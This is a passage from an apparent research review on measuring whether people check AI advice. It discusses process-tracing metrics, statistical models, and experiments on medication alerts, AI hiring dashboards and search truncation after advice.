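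A cut-off set for mouse data shouldn't be applied to eye tracking. *Influence of the Manner of Information Presentation on Risky Choice* excluded only fixations shorter than 50 milliseconds, and in Franco-Watkins and Johnson's open display the average look lasted 271 milliseconds, so a limit of 200 would probably remove many real looks. Even with a mouse, 200 milliseconds may be enough to recognise a familiar number but not to read "Defaulted on a loan last year". The safest course is to fix a threshold before seeing the data and repeat the main analysis with a lower and a higher one. If diagnostic access falls sharply when the threshold rises from 200 to 400 milliseconds, many of the apparent checks were very short.

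Idle time distorts measures based on seconds the most. Suppose that in the version with advice Priya's phone rings and she looks away for 5 seconds, but reads the same amount as before. If no cell is open while she looks away, her view-time percentage falls from 60 to 30, because she has 3 seconds of viewing in a 10-second trial. If the pointer is resting on B's debts, the percentage rises to 80, because the 5 idle seconds count as viewing.

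Wyss and colleagues looked for such interruptions by comparing each trial's total opening time with the same person's other trials. They applied five statistical rules for outliers and removed a trial if at least three flagged it. Comparing trials within a person is sensible, because a slow reader's normal trial might look like an interruption in a fast reader's data. In a study of advice, however, an unusually short trial may be one in which the person trusted the AI and stopped, so it is better to keep short trials unless there is separate evidence of a technical fault. For suspiciously long trials, it is better to leave out only the time measures, because the record of what the person opened is usually still sound.

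Leaving the browser window can also be a sign of distraction. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* excluded five people from one experiment because their mouse data showed them switching to other windows. That is reasonable when the applicants on the board are invented, since there is nothing to look up about them. In a task about real facts, people who switch windows may be checking the AI's answer.

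A log can also lack a closing time. According to MouselabWEB's *Technical notes*, the program records the closing time when the pointer leaves the box, so an opening may have no recorded end if the browser crashes or a time limit ends the trial while the pointer is still there. When only one cell can be open at a time, a cell must have closed by the time the next one opened or, for the last cell, by the end of the trial. Dwell times calculated this way are upper limits, so the researcher should mark them and check whether the results hold without them. Access, coverage and the number of openings don't depend on closing times.

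Some interfaces let several items stay open at once. If two gauges are each open for 10 seconds and overlap for 5, their dwell times add up to 20 seconds, but the total time with at least one gauge open is only 15 seconds. View-time percentage should be based on the 15 seconds, because a percentage based on summed dwell times can exceed 100%.

The most consequential cleaning rule is the exclusion of people who open very little. Wyss and colleagues excluded 408 of 1,999 people because they opened no box in more than five of the 30 trials. *Learning in Interactive Decision-Making*, an experiment on strategic games, dropped 14 people who didn't open an average of at least six cells in each phase. People in both studies had no AI to follow, so those who opened nothing could only guess, and both papers report that their main conclusions held in the full sample. In a study of advice, someone who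 opens nothing and accepts the recommendation is showing the behaviour under study. Excluding such people would make verification look more common than it is, and would remove more people from the group with advice than from the group without it. Researchers can instead screen for inattention with questions unrelated to the board. Wyss and colleagues also did this, by asking for both age and year of birth and comparing the answers.

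### Statistical models for openings

Any access and diagnostic access are yes-or-no outcomes, which suit logistic regression. If p is the probability that a person opens the diagnostic item, the model is log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × advice, where advice is 1 if the person saw a recommendation and 0 if not. Suppose people open the diagnostic item in 80 per cent of trials without advice and 50 per cent with it. The odds are 4 to 1 without advice and 1 to 1 with it, so the odds ratio is 0.25. Readers can easily mistake this for a fall to a quarter of the original rate, so papers should give the percentages too.

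The number of openings is a count, and the simplest model for counts is Poisson regression, which estimates ratios between averages. *Gaze differences in configural and elemental evaluation during multi-attribute decision-making* used it to model eye movements between objects and within objects separately. This avoids the problems of the search-pattern index, because a trial with no moves contributes two zeros. People made 1.95 moves between objects per trial in one condition and 1.33 in the other, a ratio of 0.68, while moves within objects showed no significant difference. The difference in moves between objects remained after adjusting for longer trials in one condition. A study of advice should be careful with this adjustment, because advice may shorten the trial by ending the search, and holding trial length constant would then remove part of the effect.

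Poisson regression assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, but opening data often violate this assumption. In the first gamble experiment, students averaged 12.7 openings per problem with a standard deviation of 7.6, so the variance was more than four times the mean. Some of that spread comes from stable differences between people, and a negative binomial model, which allows extra variance, can account for much of the rest. Coverage has a ceiling, so it is usually best modeled as the number of cells opened out of eight. This model should also allow for extra variance, because someone who opens one cell is more likely to open another.

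If many people open nothing, the average number of openings can be the same whether an AI tool makes some people stop looking or makes people look less. Suppose that without advice, 90 per cent of people open at least one cell, and those who do make six openings on average, so the overall average is 5.4. One AI tool halves the share who open anything to 45 per cent, but these people still make six openings on average. Another leaves the share at 90 per cent but cuts their average to three. The overall average falls to 2.7 with either tool.

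A two-part model uses logistic regression for whether a person opened anything, then separately models the number of openings, or the logarithm of viewing time, among those who did. The second part can mislead even in a randomised experiment. If advice leads the less careful people to stop looking, those who still look are more careful on average, and their mean number of openings may rise even though the advice made nobody search more.

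Most experiments give each person many trials, and trials from the same person resemble one another, so they are not independent. Some tests of opening frequency in the gamble study had 479 degrees of freedom, which treats 40 students with 12 problems each as 480 independent observations. If 30 per cent of the variance in a measure lay between people, those 480 observations would estimate the average about as precisely as 112 independent ones (480 divided by 1 + 11 × 0.3). The largest differences in that study would probably remain significant after correcting for this, but the evidence for the smaller ones is weaker than their p-values suggest.

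Multilevel models, also called mixed-effects models, deal with this by giving each person their own baseline. Wyss and colleagues also gave each trial its own baseline, because some choices lead to more looking than others. If the same people see trials with and without advice, the model should also let the effect of advice differ between people. Otherwise, a few participants who stop checking completely can make the average effect look more certain than it is. All the models above have multilevel versions.

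### What to report, and the trouble with a single score

A study of verification can usually manage with four measures, reported for each condition and separately for right and wrong advice:

- the percentage of trials with any access
- the percentage of wrong-advice trials with diagnostic access
- average coverage
- viewing time and total task time, both in seconds

Readers can calculate view-time percentage from the last of these. Reopenings are worth adding to test whether people return to a fact that doesn't fit the advice. The search-pattern index and the share on the recommended option are worth reporting when a paper has a hypothesis about them and enough openings per trial to test it.

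Combining all the measures into one "verification score" gives a single result and a single test, but it can hide disagreement between the measures. The usual method is to put each measure in standard deviations and take the average. When the measures disagree, the result depends on the weights. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based hiring, measured how intensively people verified by time, clicks and pages visited. On one level of its interface, people who had been told about system errors spent 121 seconds on average, against 234 in the control group, but made 33 clicks against 28. That is about 0.7 standard deviations less time and 0.3 more clicks. The average of the two is −0.2, which suggests that the warning made people check slightly less, whereas the clicks alone suggest that it made them check more. The variation within both groups was large, so neither difference is strong evidence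 by itself.

Millimet and Paloyo (2026), in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, make a more general case against such scores. They prove that no linear index can guarantee consistent estimates, meaning estimates that approach the true value as the sample grows. Constructing an index is therefore a substantive choice, although researchers often treat it as a neutral step in preparing data. The paper's applications come from political economy, but an average of clicks, seconds and pages is also a linear index. Averaging openings, for example, lets six irrelevant cells make up for the one that Omar left closed.

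## Checking and errors in prescribing and hiring experiments

If checking protects people from wrong advice, those who check less should make more errors when an aid is wrong. Two experiments, one on prescribing medicines and one on shortlisting job applicants, recorded both checks and errors, which makes it possible to test this. In both, participants who looked at more of the evidence made better decisions, but it is much less clear how much the extra checking contributed.

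### Medical students, drug alerts and a drug reference

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analyses data from 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree at Australian universities. Each student worked through nine patient scenarios on a simulated prescribing system, in an experiment that Lyell's group had published in 2017 as *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. The 2019 analysis uses six of the nine scenarios, because in the other three the researchers interrupted students while they were reading about a medicine.

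Each scenario gave a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, three in the simple scenarios and eight in the complex ones. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient, and students had to prescribe all the others. They could use a built-in viewer to look up any medicine's entry in a standard Australian drug handbook, and the program logged which entries they opened and for how long. The entry for the dangerous medicine was the diagnostic item.

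The aid was a set of simulated pop-up alerts, and the researchers decided in advance which medicines would trigger them. Each student did two scenarios with correct alerts, which flagged the dangerous medicine, two with the alerts switched off, and two with incorrect alerts, which flagged a safe medicine but not the dangerous one. When the alerts were incorrect, a student could make an omission error by prescribing the dangerous medicine, a commission error by leaving out the safe one, or both.

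The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check with the drug reference, and that they should believe the reference if it contradicted an alert. Students had no time limit. Even so, they opened at least one reference entry in only 64.7 per cent of the scenarios, and 11 students never opened any.

The table shows how often students opened the entry for the dangerous medicine and how often they prescribed that medicine anyway. Each column covers 240 scenarios.

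| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opened the entry for the dangerous medicine | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Omission errors, all scenarios | 47.1% | 8.3% | 77.1% |
| Omission errors when they had opened the entry | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Omission errors when they had not opened it | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |

Opening the entry made almost no difference when the alert was correct, because students already knew from the alert what was wrong. When the alert was incorrect, students opened the entry a third as often as without alerts, and those who didn't open it nearly always missed the danger.

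The results for false alarms suggest that many students still checked after an incorrect alert, but checked the medicine it flagged. When an alert flagged a safe medicine, students opened the entry for that medicine in 48.9 per cent of scenarios, about three times as often as they opened the entry for the dangerous one. Each alert contained a direct link to the flagged medicine's entry. A count of all openings would not have shown which medicine students checked.

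### How long students looked

Lyell and colleagues separately analysed view-time percentage, the share of task time spent viewing the reference. It was 34 per cent without alerts, 18.2 per cent with correct alerts and 26.6 per cent with incorrect ones. Students opened at least one entry in 466 of the 720 scenarios, and these figures cover the 366 that remained after exclusions for missing task times and outliers. The percentages therefore describe how long students looked once they had decided to open the reference. They also count time on any medicine's entry, so viewing time may have been higher with incorrect alerts than with correct ones partly because students were reading about the medicine in the false alarm.

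Students who made an omission error spent 24.7 per cent of their time on the reference, compared with 28.4 per cent for those who avoided one. For commission errors with incorrect alerts, the figures were 23.6 and 29.7 per cent. Both differences are statistically significant but small. The researchers chose their model by comparing thirteen versions and keeping the predictors that improved the fit, which tends to make p-values too low, so the p-value of 0.035 for omission errors is not strong evidence.

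The results for complexity are another reason for caution. View-time percentage fell from 33.6 in the simple scenarios to 19.5 in the complex ones, but students made no more errors. Much of the fall is probably because the complex scenarios took longer. The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds with three medicines and 5 minutes 25 seconds with eight, so the percentages correspond to very roughly a minute of viewing in each. Students had more medicines to check in that minute, but they opened the entry for the dangerous medicine about as often.

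### Errors after opening the right entry

Students who opened the entry for the dangerous medicine still prescribed it 35 per cent of the time without alerts and 46 per cent of the time with incorrect alerts. When an alert falsely flagged a medicine, students who opened that medicine's entry, which contradicted the alert, still left the medicine out in 45.9 per cent of cases. The similarity between the 46 and 45.9 per cent figures is a coincidence.

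A student can therefore open an entry without reading or understanding it. Suppose Amir, one of the students, opens the entry for a medicine that is unsafe for people with kidney disease. He might look up the dose and close the entry before he reaches the warning. He might read the warning but not connect it with a test result in the patient's history. Or he might make the connection but decide that the system would have alerted him if it mattered. Viewing time might help identify the first case.

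Lyell and colleagues link these errors to "looking-but-not-seeing", the inattentive processing that Manzey and colleagues described. A separate analysis gives this some support, since students who made omission errors put in less mental effort than those who didn't. There was no such difference for commission errors.

Even with no alerts, 35 per cent of the students who opened the right entry missed the danger, so much of the problem has nothing to do with automation. Only the increase from 35 to 46 per cent could be due to the alerts, and it could easily be chance, since the 46 per cent comes from 17 errors in 37 scenarios.

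The influence of the false alarms is clearer. Without alerts, students left out the comparable safe medicine about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 45.9 per cent among those who had seen a false alarm and opened the entry. This may be because a false alarm is hard to refute. Amir has to make sure that nothing in the entry supports the alert, and he may feel that leaving out a useful medicine is a safer mistake than prescribing a harmful one.

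By a rough estimate from the table, less than half of the harm from incorrect alerts came from students opening the right entry less often. Omission errors rose by 30 percentage points, from 47.1 to 77.1 per cent. If students had opened the right entry as rarely as they did with incorrect alerts, but openers and non-openers had each made errors at the rates seen without alerts, the overall error rate would have been 54 per cent, a rise of 7 points. If the error rates from the incorrect-alert scenarios are used instead, the effect of fewer openings is 12 points.

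Most of the remainder comes from students who left the entry closed. They missed the danger 57.5 per cent of the time without alerts and 82.8 per cent with incorrect ones. Without alerts, some of them probably knew from memory that the medicine was dangerous and didn't need to look it up. When the alert system gave no warning, students who would otherwise have looked it up may have joined this group, or the lack of a warning may have made students think less about the medicine. The log can't separate these explanations because both happen while the entry is closed.

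### Shortlisting applicants with a layered dashboard

*Check the box!*, which Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues published in 2023, tested 93 people, 90 per cent of them full-time students. Participants assessed applicants for two jobs, head of a marketing department and branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each job, they had up to ten minutes to choose and rank the best five of ten applicants. A dashboard showed ratings of the applicants, supposedly by AI, but this aid was simulated too. The researchers had built it with prototyping software and written the errors into it.

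The first level of the dashboard showed all ten applicants with their ratings and a few keywords. Clicking on an applicant opened the second level, an overview of that person's education, work experience and personality that led to more detailed pages. The third level contained the transcript of a chatbot interview about the applicant's personality. Each task contained three planted errors. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could discover these errors only on the second level.

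Time, clicks and pages visited on the second level, including its detail pages, correlated with the number of suitable applicants chosen, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.49. The correlations were weaker on the third level, from 0.12 to 0.23, as one would expect if the evidence that mattered was elsewhere. Even a correlation of 0.49 means that checking was associated with only about a quarter of the variation in correct choices. However, scores had little room to vary, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five.

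The researchers also removed four people who had been unusually quick in both tasks, some of whom may have simply accepted the ratings.

### What a warning changed

Kupfer and colleagues randomly gave participants one of three sets of instructions. The control group read only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that AI had calculated the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. The third group read that data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

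The responsibility notice made no significant difference to checking, although participants who received it reported feeling more responsible than the control group (3.5 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them, so such a notice adds little.

The error warning had some effect. The table compares the warned and control groups, and an asterisk marks each difference the paper reports as significant.

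| Average per person | Task 1, control | Task 1, warned | Task 2, control | Task 2, warned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds on level 2 overview | 234 | 121 | 285 | 244 |
| Seconds on level 2 detail pages | 48 | 74 | 44 | 61 |
| Seconds on level 3 | 27 | 36 | 15 | 32* |
| Clicks on level 2 overview | 27.5 | 33.3 | 28.9 | 34.8 |
| Clicks on level 2 detail pages | 12.5 | 22.1 | 13.7 | 21.4 |
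| Clicks on level 3 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 2.9* |
| Pages visited, level 2 overview | 7.4 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Pages visited, level 2 detail | 8.3 | 15.2* | 8.4 | 14.8 |
| Pages visited, level 3 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3* |

The warned group scored higher in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Only four of the differences were significant, and three of those were in time, clicks and pages for the chatbot transcripts in task 2, which are close to being one result. This extra checking was in the wrong place, because the transcripts contained none of the planted errors.

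The two exceptions are the times on the second-level overview. In task 1 the warned group visited slightly more of these pages than the control group but spent about half as long on them, roughly 15 seconds per page against 32. The warning may have given people something to look for, so they skimmed the overview and went on to the detail pages. Or they may have tried to look at more pages within ten minutes and read less carefully. The total time on all the levels below the first doesn't show which explanation is right. The warned group spent 231 seconds there in task 1 and the control group 310, so the warned group checked more pages in less time.

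When indicators conflict like this, they probably measure different things. Which pages people opened is the better guide to whether they reached the evidence, and time is more useful for comparing people who opened the same pages.

The figure of 121 seconds is also somewhat doubtful. A standard test on the three groups' printed averages and standard deviations gives a difference significant at about the 2 per cent level, but the paper reports no significant difference in time for that task. The paper's test may have combined the levels, or the 121 may be a misprint.

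The warning didn't clearly improve the shortlists. On average, the warned group chose 4.39 suitable applicants in task 1, against 4.10 in the control group, and 4.39 against 4.46 in task 2. Neither difference was significant. Warned participants rated their own decisions more highly (4.26 against 3.72 out of five), but two of the four questions behind that rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked. The higher rating may therefore partly reflect only that they had checked more.

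### Does checking cause the better decisions?

Lyell and colleagues consider it very likely that reduced checking caused prescribing errors. Every student worked with and without alerts, and the researchers balanced which scenarios appeared in which condition, so the alerts must have caused students to open fewer entries and make more omission errors. But students chose which entries to open, so the difference in errors between those who opened the right entry and those who didn't is a correlation, which doesn't establish that reduced checking caused the errors. The correlations in the hiring experiment don't establish causation either.

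Careful people may both check more and decide better. A careful student looks things up but also reads the patient's history closely, so she might notice an allergy and avoid the error without opening anything. Comparing each student's scenarios with one another would remove stable differences of this kind. These differences are probably not the whole explanation, because only 23 per cent of the variation in view-time percentage lay between students, and the rest was within the same student's scenarios. That figure leaves out scenarios in which students opened nothing.

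Doubt is harder to rule out because it can change from one decision to the next. Suppose Amir half-remembers that a medicine is bad for the kidneys. He opens its entry because of this doubt, and he would probably have left the medicine out without checking. The log shows a check followed by a correct decision, but his doubt produced both.

Knowledge can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. A student who is certain that a medicine is dangerous has no reason to open the entry and still gets the answer right. Such students lower the error rate among non-openers, which hides some of the benefit of opening. This may be one reason why, in the simple scenarios without alerts, students who opened the right entry did not make significantly fewer errors than those who didn't (40 per cent compared with 52 per cent).

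Even so, checking almost certainly prevents some errors in these tasks, though how many is uncertain. A student who doesn't know that a medicine is dangerous, and gets no alert about it, can find out only from the reference. Participants in the hiring experiment couldn't discover the planted errors without opening the second level.

The random error warning led people to check more without clearly improving their choices, but the experiment was too small to show that checking has little effect. In task 1 the warned group visited about seven more detail pages than the control group. If the correlation between detail pages and correct choices were entirely causal, seven extra pages would add about 0.25 correct choices. The warned group made 0.29 more correct choices, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.7. This result is consistent both with checking having no effect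 and with the correlation being entirely causal.

*The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, also used a clickable dashboard with an AI ranking and had much the same difficulty. Participants paid more attention to higher-ranked applicants. Those who searched more intensively chose better, and those who barely searched chose badly. Searches that covered the applicants more evenly tended to be more intensive. Participants again chose how to search, and reminding them of their responsibility or of the AI's shortcomings did not change the link between how evenly they searched and how well they chose.

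A field experiment with professional recruiters gives stronger evidence that effort matters. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a job that required mathematical ability. He randomly assigned them to receive recommendations from a perfect AI, a good AI or a less accurate AI, or to receive none, and told them which kind they had. The résumés described real people who had taken a maths test in an OECD survey, so he could score the recruiters' judgments. The platform recorded which information the recruiters uncovered in each application and how long they took.

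Recruiters with the lower-quality AI put in more effort, spent longer on the résumés and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. They also judged the applicants more accurately than recruiters with better AI. Better advice should by itself have made judgments more accurate, so the loss of accuracy must have come from how the recruiters worked. This evidence is more convincing than a correlation between clicks and accuracy, because the recruiters didn't choose which AI they got. It still doesn't show that accuracy improved because recruiters uncovered more information, since those who trusted the AI less may also have thought harder about information that everyone saw. The effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, so students like those in the other two experiments might not show them.

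### Randomising the checks

To measure more directly how checking affects decisions, researchers have to change how much people check without changing much else. The simplest way is to show a prompt to a randomly chosen group of participants. Suppose that all participants on the loan board from the earlier examples receive the AI's wrong recommendation of applicant A. Without a prompt, 40 per cent open A's payment history and 50 per cent reject the advice. With the prompt "Please check the payment history", 60 per cent open it and 62 per cent reject the advice. The prompt has raised openings by 20 percentage points and correct decisions by 12. If it affects decisions only by getting people to open the cell, and discourages nobody from opening it, then opening the cell raised the chance of a correct decision by 12 ÷ 20, or 60 percentage points, among people who opened it because of the prompt.

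The first condition is the weak point, because a message about the payment history hints that something may be wrong with it, and some people will reject A without checking it. The warning in *Check the box!* has the same weakness, because it both stated that such systems make errors and asked people to check. This is sensible in a warning for real users, but it makes the effect of checking hard to isolate.

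Prompts also have a mixed record. Lyell and colleagues describe automation bias as "stubbornly resistant" to attempts to reduce it, and the attempts they cite include an experiment with prompts to verify. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which people who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify did better than people who were only prompted. They also describe process-control studies in which participants who experienced the aid's errors in training relied on it less afterwards. Researchers can't learn much about the effects of checking from a prompt that barely changes how much people check.

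Forced opening avoids this problem because everyone in the group has to open the item. But if the program makes people open A's payment history before they can answer, they will guess that it is important. A better design would make each participant open one cell chosen at random, so that some have to open A's payment history and others, for example, B's employment. Both groups would make the same extra click, so a difference in their decisions would have to come from what the cell contained. This would show how seeing the diagnostic item affects people, including those who would never have looked. Some might click through it without reading, though, so the benefit could be smaller than for people who open it by choice.

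Randomising how easy it is to open cells, for example by adding a short delay for some participants, comes closer to ordinary checking. A delay doesn't suggest that the AI is wrong, so any effect on decisions is more likely to come from participants opening fewer cells. It could still annoy people or use up their time. The result would also apply only to people who open cells when it is quick but not when it is slow, and these may be the people a designer can influence.

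*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on reliance, separates cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that make it look more authoritative. A link to the evidence may do both. If people trust an answer more because it has a link, even when they don't click on it, a comparison between answers with and without links mixes the two effects.

No published experiment in prescribing, hiring or lending seems to have randomised forced openings or access costs in this way. Some recent experiments in other fields come close, but they change something else or several things at once. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), 65 students had to accept or reject each of eight AI suggestions for a piece of writing, and another 65 also had to justify each decision. This randomises a demand for reasons, which people can sometimes meet without consulting new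 information. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) randomly assigned 552 American adults to judge health claims with an AI that gave its answer first, with one that gave the evidence first, or by practising with sources. The paper cautions that the groups also differed in whether people committed to an initial answer, whether they could revise it and what feedback they received. A difference between the groups therefore can't be attributed to reading the evidence first.

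### Recent experiments in medicine, hiring and lending

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 in these three fields seem to focus more on the decision than on the search. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians reviewed four written cases and received AI advice on three, chosen at random. The researchers compared the quality of the clinicians' decisions with the quality they would have achieved by always following the AI. That comparison can show whether clinicians improved on the advice, but not whether they did so by going back to the patient's details.

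*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a different remedy by hiding the AI's inaccurate predictions from one group of clinicians and showing another group all the predictions. According to the full title, hiding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. A log of what clinicians opened would help explain that increase. If they searched less when no prediction appeared, they may have taken its absence as reassurance, as some of the medical students may have done when they received no alert.

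In hiring, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) uses activity on a recruiting platform to separate recruiters who "checked" the AI's recommendations from those who skipped them and searched for candidates themselves. "Checked" here means that recruiters looked at the recommendations, not that they verified them. Because recruiters chose which to do, differences between the groups may reflect the kind of recruiter or vacancy as much as the AI.

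The lending task in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) would be easy to adapt. Participants use eleven facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve a loan, then see the AI's advice and an explanation and may change their answer. Putting each fact in its own closed cell and randomly varying the delay before the cells open could help show whether going back to the facts improved their decisions.

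## Why and how search stops after advice appears

The medical students looked up the dangerous medicine less often when the alert was incorrect, which suggests that advice can cause search truncation, ending a search earlier than it would have ended otherwise. A short search alone doesn't establish truncation, because it must be compared with the search the person would have made without advice, which never took place. If Nadia opens three of the loan board's eight cells with advice, and would have opened the same three without it, the advice did not truncate her search.

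### Three patterns of truncation

Suppose three participants on the loan board all accept the recommendation to choose applicant A. The first sees the recommendation at the start and clicks A without opening any cells. The second opens three cells before the recommendation appears and one more afterward, then accepts it. The third keeps searching after the recommendation appears but opens only A's cells.

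The participant who opens only A's cells is the easiest to miss, because she may open as many cells as she would have without advice, and her total won't show that she cut short her search of B. She will catch the AI's error if it overlooked A's default, but not if it undervalued B, because that evidence is in cells she never opens. Kupfer and colleagues' hiring dashboard contained both kinds of error.

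Reasoning can narrow in a similar way. *Sensemaking and AI*, by di Prisco and Dello Russo, reports three experiments on how people respond to unexpected suggestions from an AI that gives no reasons. Participants whose own approach to the task had just failed were more likely to accept the suggestion blindly, but also more likely to work hard at explaining it. In think-aloud recordings, participants seemed to fixate on why the AI might be right and ignore the other clues available. A long delay between advice and answer is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the advice.

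### When stopping is sensible

The earlier calculation of when Nadia should pay a fee to check applies a general rule. A person should open another item only if the expected gain in accuracy, multiplied by the stake, exceeds the cost of opening it. The gain in accuracy is the increase in the chance of choosing correctly, and the stake is how much better a right choice is than a wrong one.

Suppose a person must choose between two options that are equally likely to be right. The stake is 1, and they can pay 0.15 to open an item that shows which option is right.

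| | Chance of being right without opening | Chance of being right after opening | Gain × stake | Worth the cost of 0.15? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Advice that is 90% accurate | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | No |
| Advice that is 70% accurate | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | Yes |

Opening the item always leaves the person with 0.85, the value of a right answer minus the cost. Accepting advice unchecked is worth 0.9 on average if the advice is right 90 per cent of the time and 0.7 if it is right 70 per cent of the time, so stopping is sensible only in the first case. If the person stops, the log shows no openings after the advice in either case, so less search doesn't by itself show overreliance. Even a person who sensibly stops after the 90 per cent advice will accept wrong advice, and so overrely, one time in ten.

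In this example, checking is worthwhile whenever the advice is less than 85 per cent accurate. If the stake doubles to 2, the threshold rises to 92.5 per cent, and even the 90 per cent advice is worth checking. People can only act on the accuracy they believe the AI has. Someone who thinks a 70 per cent AI is right 90 per cent of the time is following the rule correctly from a false belief. Telling them the AI's real accuracy might help, whereas someone who already knows it might benefit more if the item were quicker to open.

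Most real evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the item is only a clue that points to the right option 80 per cent of the time, independently of the AI. Without advice, the clue raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8, so it is well worth opening. With the 90 per cent advice it adds nothing, because the AI is still more likely to be right when the two disagree. With the 70 per cent advice it raises accuracy from 0.7 to 0.8, a gain smaller than the cost of opening it. Stopping is then sensible with either AI, so researchers need to know how conclusive the unopened items were before they call stopping a mistake.

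The rule can also end search too soon because it is based only on the value of the next item. Two independent clues of this kind could together overturn the 90 per cent advice, but neither could alone. Switching when both contradict the AI would raise accuracy from 0.9 to 0.928. If opening each clue carried a penalty of only 0.01, it would be worth opening one, and then the other if the first contradicted the AI. But under the rule the first clue has a value of zero, so search would not start.

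### Finding the moment when search stops

Researchers can estimate how much advice truncates search by comparing matched trials with and without advice. Each participant can do both kinds of trial, while the researcher rotates which pairs of applicants come with advice. Differences between people and between applicants then balance out on average.

Bharadhwaj and Srivastava (2018), in *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing*, compared the same people's browsing with and without suggestions outside the laboratory, although the suggestions were ordinary browser shortcuts, not AI advice. Eighty volunteers installed an extension that controlled their new tab page, and the researchers secretly changed the display every five days. On average, volunteers visited 15 per cent more different websites when the page was blank than when it displayed the browser's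 usual icons. None of them visited more sites with the icons. This is evidence that suggestions can narrow where people look, but not that people stopped looking sooner.

Matched trials can show that people searched less with advice, but the number of cells they opened in each trial can't show when they stopped. Suppose the recommendation appears midway through a trial. Priya might open five cells before it and one after, or one before and five after. She opens six cells either way, but the advice seems to have ended her search only in the first case. The log therefore needs to record when she opened each cell and when the advice appeared.

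From these times, the researcher can calculate the hazard of stopping, which is the number of searches that end after a given opening divided by the number that reached that opening. In the invented figures below, the recommendation appears immediately after the third opening in half the trials and never in the other half.

| Openings so far | No advice: searches that got this far | Ended here | Hazard | Advice after third opening: searches that got this far | Ended here | Hazard |
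| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 4 | 90 | 18 | 20% | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| 5 | 72 | 18 | 25% | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| 6 | 54 | 27 | 50% | 36 | 18 | 50% |

Forty searches ended as soon as the advice appeared, but about ten of them would have ended there anyway, so the advice stopped about 30. The researcher can't tell which ones. In Nadia's log, the last cell closed at 5.6 seconds and she clicked her choice at 7.8. If the advice had appeared at 6.5 seconds, it would have seemed to end a search that she may already have finished. Counting everyone who stops after the advice as truncation would therefore exaggerate the effect of the advice.

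Some participants will finish before the third opening and never see the advice. The comparison should exclude them and anyone who finishes equally early in the trials without advice, so the program has to mark the point in those trials where the advice would have appeared.

The later rows are harder to interpret than the first. After the third opening, 90 searches continue without advice and 60 with it. The people who keep searching despite advice are probably more careful or more doubtful than average. Equal hazards at the fourth opening could therefore mean that the advice no longer has any effect, or that it still shortens the searches of people who would otherwise have searched longer than most.

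Randomising when advice appears helps show whether it causes people to stop searching. If the recommendation appears after participants open two cells in some trials and four or six in others, researchers can make a fair comparison at each of those points. If the jump in stopping shifts with the timing of the advice, that is strong evidence that the advice caused it. If people usually stop after four cells regardless of when the advice appears, habit or tiredness is a better explanation. Random timing also makes it harder for participants to learn when advice will come and rush through cells to get it.

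Comparing correct with incorrect advice shows whether the evidence influenced when people stopped searching. Participants who have seen nothing diagnostic can't tell whether the recommendation is right, so they should stop equally often after correct and incorrect advice. A's payment history is diagnostic, so if participants who have already opened it stop and accept A as often when it shows a default as when it is clean, the history did not affect their decision.

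Researchers can also test whether people stop too soon by varying the AI's accuracy and telling participants how accurate it is. Under the stopping rule, people should search more with a 70 per cent accurate AI than with a 90 per cent accurate one. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked harder when their AI was less accurate, which is consistent with the rule but doesn't show that they searched enough.

### AI summaries in Google search

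Since 2024, Google has put AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of many results pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyses what 900 US adults did after Google searches in March 2025, based on data from an app that recorded the pages they visited.

| Share of visits to a results page | With AI summary | Without AI summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
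| Clicked on a result link | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a link inside the summary | 1% | n/a |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People who saw a summary opened fewer pages and ended their browsing sessions more often, which looks like truncation. But a session counted as ended when someone left the browser for five seconds or more, which might include switching to another program to write down what they had found. The data also don't show what people read on the results page, where ordinary results come with short extracts.

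The larger problem is that searches with summaries differed from those without. Pew found summaries on 8 per cent of searches of one or two words, 53 per cent of searches of ten words or more, and 60 per cent of those that began with a question word. Someone who types the name of their bank will probably click through to it, and Google has little reason to show a summary. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg may leave as soon as they see the answer, whether it appears in a summary or an ordinary extract. In that case, they would have stopped just as early without the summary.

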